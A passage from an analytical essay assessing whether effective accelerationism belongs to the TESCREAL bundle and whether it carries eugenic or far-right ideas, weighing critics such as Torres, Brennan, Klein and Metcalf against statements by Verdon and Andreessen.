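Torres concludes that this is a family dispute and that neither e/acc nor "doomer" needs a letter in the acronym, because both are variants of the same movement. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, evidently agrees. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its web page about the paper, repeats Torres's judgement that the two visions of the future are "more or less identical".

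| | e/acc | Longtermism | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from AGI | Negligible; delay is the greater danger | Possible extinction, so a top priority | A distraction from what existing systems do |
| Regulation | Opposed; competition and open-source models will keep AI safe | Needed for AGI, though many longtermists otherwise favour markets | Needed for the systems in use now |
| Space expansion | A central aim, measured in energy | A central aim for leading longtermists, measured in good lives | Not an aim |
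| Posthumans | Welcome, including machines | Welcome to leading longtermists, if conscious | Gebru and Torres see a revival of eugenics |
| Present harms | Growth and markets will deal with them | Real, but small beside the loss of the whole future | The main subject |

White reaches a similar conclusion in Citation Needed without tracing the ideologies' history. She writes that both camps assume AGI will arrive soon. In her view, people who expect AI to kill everyone or cure every disease have little attention left for underpaid data workers, biased algorithms or artists who are losing their rights, and this benefits the companies that profit. She objects to journalists who present the AI debate as a contest between the two camps, since most people who want responsible AI belong to neither. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, likewise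 call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin".

White is right that there are more than two sides, but she gives no evidence that worry about one kind of harm reduces the public's concern about another. Whether AGI is near is also a factual question, and it is much more pressing now than when she wrote in 2023 because AI has advanced so quickly since.

The argument has lately become more political. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Tech Policy Press, September 2026), Maréchal uses the TESCREAL ideologies to describe an "AI cult". She considers it one half of "technofascism", the other being the Dark Enlightenment, the anti-democratic thought of Land and Curtis Yarvin. She used to dismiss these beliefs as too absurd to debate, but changed her mind in 2025 when she saw "kooks" in power dismantling public institutions. Her main example is Musk, who expects AI to surpass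 all of humanity's combined intelligence within five years. Colleagues have told her that the acronym puts them off, and she is happy to use other names for the same beliefs.

A month later, Wallens (2026) argued in *Red Lines* that technology industrialists use warnings of rogue AI to conceal reactionary aims. Her targets include former employees as well as chief executives, though the theory is harder to believe of someone who gave up a well-paid job to issue the warning.

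### Where the two camps part

Two movements can share a goal and still want opposite things done about it. Bostrom showed how in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. Suppose that civilisation could flourish for D years, and that a pause in AI development would last T years and lower the probability of extinction by Δp. If each year of the future is worth the same, the pause costs about T/D of the future's value and saves about Δp of it. It is worth having when

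Δp > T/D

If D is a billion years, a ten-year pause is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than one in 100 million. Anyone who cares about the cosmic future should therefore accept long delays for small gains in safety.

Verdon cares about the cosmic future, so a "near zero" risk isn't enough to justify speed. He must also show that a pause would not make AI safer, or that it would bring its own dangers. He makes the second argument when he calls deceleration "the real killer". So his dispute with longtermists is mostly about facts, as Torres says.

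Andreessen fits the classification less well. His manifesto lists "existential risk" among the enemies. Torres explains this by saying that Andreessen does worry about existential risks but thinks the decels are the main one. This stretches the term, which refers to threats of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Andreessen's complaint is that if AI is slowed at all, people will die whom it could have saved, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

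Torres traces this claim to the Extropians' "proactionary principle", under which people should count the harm of not building a technology as well as the harm of building it. That is sensible, but it doesn't justify calling deceleration murder. Most people distinguish between failing to save someone and killing them. If Andreessen rejects that distinction, his argument also works against him, because anyone who rushes out an AI system that kills people would be a murderer too. He also says that "any" deceleration will cost lives, but delaying an image generator is unlikely to cost any.

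Torres has a better case with Verdon. The founders claimed that indifference to biology sets e/acc apart from transhumanism, but Bostrom and Ord would also accept non-biological successors. Bostrom thinks that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature could itself be an existential catastrophe, and Ord writes that preserving humanity forever as it is might squander its legacy. Elsewhere Verdon recommends merging people with machines and calls this the "transhumanist path forward". He named his company Extropic, after a word the Extropians had popularised three decades earlier. The name proves little on its own, but Verdon also shares the Extropians' faith in markets and unlimited growth. Giulio Prisco, a cosmist, welcomed the resemblance and called e/acc a new instance of a "common spirit".

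The similarities between these ideologies are of little use in politics. Yudkowsky wants an international ban on advanced AI, while Verdon wants no compulsory safety rules at all. E/acc supporters celebrated Donald Trump's 2024 election victory and, as Ecstatic Integration reported, Vice-President JD Vance's call in Paris in February 2025 for lighter regulation of AI. In September 2026 an X account linked to the US Department of War announced that the country would "NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an article in a London student newspaper. Maréchal says the believers are now in power, but if effective altruists belong to the same cult, at least some of its members are out of favour with the government.

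### Replies to the label

Verdon, the only e/acc founder whose views on the comparison Torres reports, largely accepts it. In a 2023 interview, before Torres's essay appeared, he said that EA and e/acc "align on quite a few things" and that both care about civilisation and the benefit of all. He thinks they differ in what they optimise for and in EA's obsession with "fictitious stories" of doom. Andreessen seems to have enjoyed the label. His Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList" for a while, according to Torres (2023) in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

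The serious objections have come from other people the label covers, or from their sympathisers. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders would miss. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections, free speech and equality before the law.

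Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who joins it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of what people mean by AGI, similarly warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, may see their target as more uniform than it is. This is a good objection to grouping the TESCREAL ideologies together, but a weaker reason to exclude e/acc's founders from the group, because they endorse most of these ideas in their own words.

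Torres also accuses longtermists of being willing to sacrifice living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a vast future. Brennan answers that philosophers in these movements generally treat such conclusions as paradoxes to escape, and that people who work on AI risk mostly do so because they expect dangerous AI within decades. Taken literally, the inequality above would justify a ten-year pause for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, but someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten does not need to rely on such small probabilities.

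Brennan also criticizes Torres's own politics. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan asks who would enforce the moratorium, and points out that for most of human history about half of all children died before the age of 15, compared with 4 percent today. Torres's position on whether to stop AGI is close to Yudkowsky's and far from Verdon's, which complicates Torres's classification but doesn't show that it is wrong about e/acc.

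One effective altruist has answered the charge of eschatology differently, pointing out that theologians and political thinkers of the early and mid twentieth century made similar complaints about other doctrines. In 1949, for instance, the philosopher Karl Löwith described modern theories of progress, including Marxism, as Christian hopes in secular form. Left-wing critics of e/acc might hesitate to use this argument because it applies equally well to socialism.

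Some left-wing transhumanists object to the TESCREAL idea. In 2023 the sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, both left-wing futurists, compared it to a conspiracy theory and complained that it left out their own tradition. Hughes had argued in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* that democratic governments should regulate enhancement technologies and make them available to everyone. His career shows that a transhumanist need not be a libertarian, but this does not defend Verdon, who is close to being one.

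### Shared people and eugenic ancestry

There is strong evidence that the TESCREAL ideologies share people with the AI laboratories, but little that they share people with e/acc. Thiel, Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn all backed DeepMind early on, and Tallinn later invested in Anthropic. But Gebru and Torres are explaining the race to build AGI, which began long before e/acc, and Verdon came to e/acc from quantum computing. Torres (2026) reports in *The Media Is Failing Us* having been active in the TESCREAL movement from 2009 to 2019, and so knows longtermism from the inside but left before e/acc existed.

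The best evidence that the two positions overlap is that people have moved between them or hold parts of both. Yudkowsky founded his institute to hasten AI and later became the best-known advocate of stopping it. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI during the crisis of November 2023, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything except" human-level AI.

The weakest of the claims, as applied to e/acc, is that it descends from eugenics. The line runs from Galton to Huxley, from Huxley to the Extropians, and from the Extropians to Verdon, who borrowed a word and some ideas from them. The racist messages of 1996 are damning for the people who wrote them, but Verdon was not one of them. In their notes, e/acc's founders welcome machine minds, which is alarming for other reasons, but they don't plan to breed or engineer better human beings.

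The founders rely on a theorem by Ronald Fisher, a leading eugenicist who devoted about a third of the book in which he published it to eugenics. A critic could cite this as a more direct link, but biologists of every political opinion use Fisher's work, and citing it doesn't make someone a eugenicist. To connect e/acc with eugenics, a critic has to show that its adherents hold eugenic beliefs or admire someone for holding them. The obvious person to consider is Nick Land, whom the founders credit by name and who, as White notes, has openly advocated eugenics.

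## The charge that e/acc carries libertarian and far-right ideas

Critics who connect e/acc with the far right tend to treat three separate claims as one. The first is that e/acc's founders took their central idea from Nick Land, who became an opponent of democracy. The second is that Marc Andreessen has publicly honoured both Land and an early ally of Mussolini. The third is that investors sympathetic to e/acc backed Donald Trump in 2024. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people can borrow an idea from a man whose politics they reject, and an investor may support a candidate simply because he expects lighter regulation.

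The libertarian part of the charge is easy to support. Verdon wants a "separation of AI and state", and Andreessen's "patron saints" include the free-market economists Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and Milton Friedman. But most libertarians are not on the far right, so critics need separate evidence that e/acc carries far-right ideas.

### Land before and after his turn to the right

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) in 1995. The group mixed French theory with science fiction, rave music and amphetamines. *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), Kritik Bakış's reprint of a New Yorker article, describes Land's 1994 talk "Meltdown", which he gave to an audience worn out by the previous night's rave. He began by announcing that "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity".

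He meant a feedback loop in which markets pay for better machines, the machines make markets faster and more profitable, and the profits pay for the next machines. Land thought the loop had been running since the Renaissance, that governments could not control it, and that it would end in a machine intelligence that did not need people. In 1993 he had called capitalism "an invasion from the future", as if a coming AI were reaching back in time to assemble itself out of human beings.

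Land left academia in the late 1990s after a breakdown, moved to Shanghai, and re-emerged as a reactionary. His 2012 essay "The Dark Enlightenment" gave neoreaction its name and a philosophy. Land argued that democracies ruin themselves by continually transferring resources from productive people to unproductive ones. He also wrote in favour of what he called "hyper-racism", which Breland describes as a form of eugenics. Land thought successful people would marry one another, and later alter their children's genes, until they formed a separate genetic elite. Neoreaction's other leading writer is Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who wants to turn states into companies under a chief executive.

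Land is milder in conversation. In an October 2025 interview for the Spectator, *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, he told Sobchak that he worries about mass immigration "because I like liberalism". He thinks liberalism can survive only among people who share English habits of trust and procedure.

### What e/acc's founders took from him

Land tweeted "I like e/acc" in August 2023, and he has acknowledged that his approval risks "cursing" the movement. The founders credit him by name in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, so Breland was not quite right when he wrote in Mother Jones that they had avoided admitting their debt to him, probably because of his reputation. Verdon has been less forthcoming in conversation. He told Fridman that the goal was for the "human techno-capital memetic machine" to become self-aware and "hyperstitiously engineer its own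 growth", and he explained both terms without mentioning where they came from. "Hyperstition" is a CCRU coinage for an idea that comes true because people believe it. The "technocapital singularity", which Torres connects with singularitarianism, is a phrase from the first line of Land's "Meltdown".

E/acc did inherit its vocabulary and its picture of capitalism from earlier accelerationism, but it is much less clear that it inherited any far-right politics. Land had the idea of technocapital years before he became a neoreactionary, when the CCRU was, in Sobchak's words, "ostensibly Marxist". Mark Fisher, who also belonged to the CCRU, became a prominent left-wing critic of neoliberalism. The first people to adopt Noys's word "accelerationism" were leftists who hoped that automation would bring socialism.

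QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026), a repost of an Aeon essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, gives a different account of the inheritance. Lê, who has written a book on Land, thinks that Land changed political sides but always wanted to undermine the human belief that reality revolves around us. As a young man Land expected revolution to do this, but by 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better. If Lê is right, Land carried his contempt for human purposes from the left to the right, and the e/acc founders' indifference to the "biological substrate" seems to come from it.

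Yet e/acc's best-known supporters contradict Land on the fate of humanity. "Nothing human makes it out of the near future," Land said in 1994. Verdon expects the market to select for AI systems that serve people, and Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is". Lê thinks the effective accelerationists have misunderstood Land. Their left-wing critics make a similar point more dismissively. The software engineer Thomas Murphy called e/acc "Nick Land diluted for LinkedIn", and when Xenogothic's Mattie Colquhoun discussed the movement on the podcast Acid Horizon, the hosts titled the episode "Nick Land for Tech Bros". Both jokes somewhat help e/acc's defence against the charge of far-right ideas, because the founders left out much of what makes Land frightening.

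In The New Atlantis, Asparouhova also describes the technologists who read Land and Yarvin as a separate faction from e/acc, one that blamed America's managerial class for the country's troubles and whose members backed J. D. Vance and Blake Masters in 2022. She cites a Twitter poll in which e/acc's followers split about evenly between left and right. The poll is weak evidence because it was informal and its respondents were self-selected, and it predates the 2024 election, but nobody has produced better figures showing that e/acc's followers lean right.

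### The neo-Nazis who use the same word

Some readers will know the word "accelerationism" only from reports about terrorism. On 15 March 2019 Brenton Tarrant murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. In a section of his manifesto on accelerationism as a tactic, he argued that real change comes only from crisis, so his side should destabilize society. White supremacists of this kind, often called militant accelerationists, hope to provoke a race war and build a white state after society collapses. When Australia's security agency raised its terrorism threat level in August 2024, its head, Mike Burgess, listed "accelerationists", meaning neo-Nazis, among the threats.

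Neo-Nazi accelerationists have almost nothing in common with e/acc. Noys had used "accelerationism" for a desire to radicalise capitalism on the principle of "the worse the better". The neo-Nazis kept that principle but dropped the capitalism. Verdon and Andreessen support capitalism and reject the idea that worse conditions are better. Verdon, for example, told Fridman that people cooperate far more when a civilisation is growing than when it is shrinking and they must decide how to divide its resources.

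The confusion still affects serious criticism. In *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Metcalf (2025) defines accelerationism as advancing forces that hasten "the collapse of existing institutions", and applies this definition to both racist militias and Silicon Valley. The definition fits Tarrant well and could fit a technologist who wants to demolish government agencies, but it doesn't fit a wish for more companies, energy and people.

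### Andreessen's patron saints

The case that e/acc's supporters admire the far right depends heavily on Andreessen. Near the end of his manifesto, he lists some fifty "patron saints of techno-optimism", including Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. According to the New Yorker, he has also called Land his "favorite philosopher". Marinetti was the Italian poet who launched Futurism in 1909 with a manifesto in praise of speed, machines and war. Ten years later he helped write the founding programme of Mussolini's Fascists.

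Besides listing Marinetti, Andreessen paraphrases a passage of the 1909 manifesto in which Marinetti calls poetry a violent assault on unknown forces, replacing "poetry" with "technology". He leaves out Marinetti's glorification of war and scorn for women.

Defenders can reply that citing an author doesn't mean adopting his politics. Andreessen's list of "patron saints" supports them, since it also includes Bertrand Russell, a socialist, and Brad DeLong, an economist who served in the Clinton administration, and nobody takes Andreessen for a follower of either. He also names authoritarianism among his enemies and writes approvingly of the strength of liberal democracies, which Land would not do. Still, "patron saint" is a term of honour, and by 2023 Land had been writing publicly against democracy for more than a decade. The fairest reading is that Andreessen loves how men like Land wrote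 about technology and isn't much bothered by what else they wanted.

That attitude may matter even if he shares none of their politics, because it makes them respectable. In early 2026, The New Yorker's reporter joined about a hundred guests at a party for Land in a San Francisco mansion. The organiser, Wolf Tivy, told the reporter that five years earlier he would have thrown a New Yorker writer out. "Now everything's different," he said. Yarvin and Land met there for the first time. But the young employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney who gathered round Land afterwards asked about human destiny and whether to have children, and the reporter noticed no particular right-wing sympathies in their questions. They seemed drawn to Land as a prophet of AI.

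New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023) quotes at length a New York Times column in which Klein called Andreessen's manifesto "reactionary futurism". Klein's argument, which does not rely on Land or Marinetti, is that the manifesto combines a reactionary's gloom about modern society with a futurist's hopes for the future. As an example of the gloom, Andreessen claims that society has suffered six decades of demoralisation under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Klein thought Andreessen "yearns for a kind of person, not just a kind of technology", someone bold and aggressive whom lesser people hold back.

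Klein's best evidence is that Andreessen laments the nuclear power stations America never built but ignores the advances in solar, wind and batteries that public policy helped to produce. Klein suspects that Andreessen leaves out this success because it makes heroes of the people he treats as villains.

He concedes that regulators have been too hard on nuclear power and that the left has trouble valuing individual achievement. He shares part of Andreessen's complaint but disagrees about whom to blame. "Reactionary" is a reasonable word for someone who thinks his society took a wrong turn sixty years ago and treats those responsible as enemies. It is also much milder than "fascist", which later critics preferred.

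### The alliance with Trump

During the 2024 campaign, Lê writes, technology figures close to e/acc supported Trump with donations and constant memes. Andreessen explained his support to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in January 2025, saying he had long backed Democrats until the Biden administration's approach to regulating cryptocurrency and AI drove him away. That month Trump announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure, with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle.

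Metcalf, who names e/acc, Verdon and Andreessen, sees a deeper connection between the far right and the technology investors in their shared wish to get round democratic politics. He quotes a 2010 speech in which Peter Thiel called technology an "incredible alternative to politics", because it lets someone change the world without persuading people who will never agree. Verdon similarly told Fridman that the way to change the world is to build a company "rather than, say, pressuring politicians or creating nonprofits".

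Metcalf's main example is DOGE, the office through which Elon Musk cut federal agencies in 2025 and, Metcalf says, began replacing civil servants with AI. But Musk is a poor representative of e/acc. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Verdon complained to Fridman that Musk favoured regulating AI. E/acc's principle of "separation of AI and state" should also rule out a government that runs on centrally controlled AI. Metcalf doesn't show that e/acc's supporters abandoned this principle once their allies were in office, though some may have.

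In a May 2025 essay for Techdirt, the former technology executive Mike Brock calls e/acc "a fascist disposition wrapped in techno-futurism". He argues that its leaders glorify speed and power, regard democratic oversight as weakness, and appoint themselves judges of humanity's future. But Mussolini wanted nothing to exist outside the state, while Verdon wants the state to leave AI alone, a difference that the comparison with fascism leaves out.

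Brock is more convincing about how the movement treats its critics. He says the label "decel" casts doubters as morally suspect as well as mistaken. Verdon told Fridman about a "decel mind virus complex" and suggested that foreign adversaries had used the internet to amplify ideologies that favor slowing down, though he admitted that this was "more conspiratorial". Seeing opponents as infected, or as unwitting tools of a foreign power, gives people an excuse not to listen to them. But insulting critics is different from silencing them, and Verdon defends free speech so broadly that he would extend it to language models.

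In *The rise of end times fascism*, a Guardian essay, Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor (2025) mention e/acc only briefly, as something that Andreessen "and others have embraced". Their subject is the wider right, which they say expects catastrophe and is building bunkers for the chosen few, whether on Mars, behind a fortified border or in a private city. They argue that today's far right has no credible vision of a hopeful future, unlike the fascists of the 1930s, who promised their followers a golden age after the final battle. This description fits e/acc poorly, because Verdon started the movement to spread what he calls "viral optimism", and even if that optimism is foolish, he isn't expecting collapse.

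They do, however, report that Andreessen and Thiel have backed the movement for corporate city-states such as Próspera, a semi-autonomous enclave on a Honduran island. Supporters of the movement, including the investor Balaji Srinivasan, speak of "exit", the right of people with means to leave behind taxes and the other obligations of citizenship. Funding places where companies make the rules is better evidence of impatience with democracy than Andreessen's list of saints or his borrowed line about poetry.

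In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, Toscano (2026) lists Andreessen's enthusiasm for Marinetti among the signs of "technofascism", along with Musk's promotion of European far-right parties. He writes about the technology industry's power in general, and above all about Palantir, which supplies data analysis to armies and immigration police. Toscano warns that it is "tempting to over-emphasise the importance of the discourse of the tech-right", because liberal and conservative governments alike built the instruments that the right now uses. He also notes that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, began describing himself as a lifelong Democrat after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. If executives can change sides that quickly, contracts probably explain more of their politics than e/acc or any other doctrine does.

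The investors who backed Trump may not have got what they wanted. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* mocks effective accelerationists for hurting their own cause. In September 2026 AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with Trump. Verdon's objection is to compulsory rules, but an understanding between the White House and the leading companies is closer to the "government backed AI cartel" he fears than to anything he wanted from the election. The investors are still responsible for the president they helped elect, even if he disappointed them. Their disappointment does count against Metcalf's theory of a common strategy, since allies with the same plan would not have split so soon over AI.

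### Is decentralisation an answer?

Verdon replies that e/acc is a movement against concentrated power. In a March 2023 audio discussion with Andreessen, partially transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said the founders had bonded over their dislike of "those that seek to control our lives". He told Fridman that the movement was neither left nor right but "more like up versus down".

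Verdon explained the principle to Fridman with an analogy from quantum computing. Quantum bits are fragile, so engineers spread each piece of information over many of them so that a fault in one place does no lasting damage. He thinks a society should spread its power in the same way, because people "can get corrupted, they can get bought out", and he gave the crisis at OpenAI as an example. He added that no amount of control will satisfy a government whose goal is safety, since it can always ask for a little more surveillance to make people a little safer.

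A left-wing critic of the police or the intelligence agencies would recognise that argument, and it is hard to imagine a fascist making it. Verdon has continued to make it. In Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), an interview in a libertarian magazine, he discusses a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms. In April 2026 he debated concentrated power and open-source AI with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's firm. Buterin, who also fears concentrated power, has proposed a variant called d/acc, which would deliberately favour technologies that help people defend themselves. Verdon described d/acc to Fridman as a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety.

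Verdon is far less worried about concentrated wealth. When Fridman asked why people criticise billionaires, Verdon answered that many prefer a "victim mindset" to learning how the system works. He had just compared great fortunes to "proof of stake voting", a cryptocurrency system in which people who hold more coins have more say in running the network. He argued that billionaires have earned their say by investing well, while politicians win office because they "speak the best on TV".

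Land starts from a similar contrast and concludes that democracy should go. He writes in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that accelerationism predicts "you'll be too slow to deal with it coherently", which leaves little room for elections and public debate. Verdon doesn't go that far. He was talking about who should invest money, not who should vote, and he had said earlier in the interview that anyone who deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, which requires courts and laws. But he wants markets to settle most questions about AI, and people without capital can influence markets only as customers.
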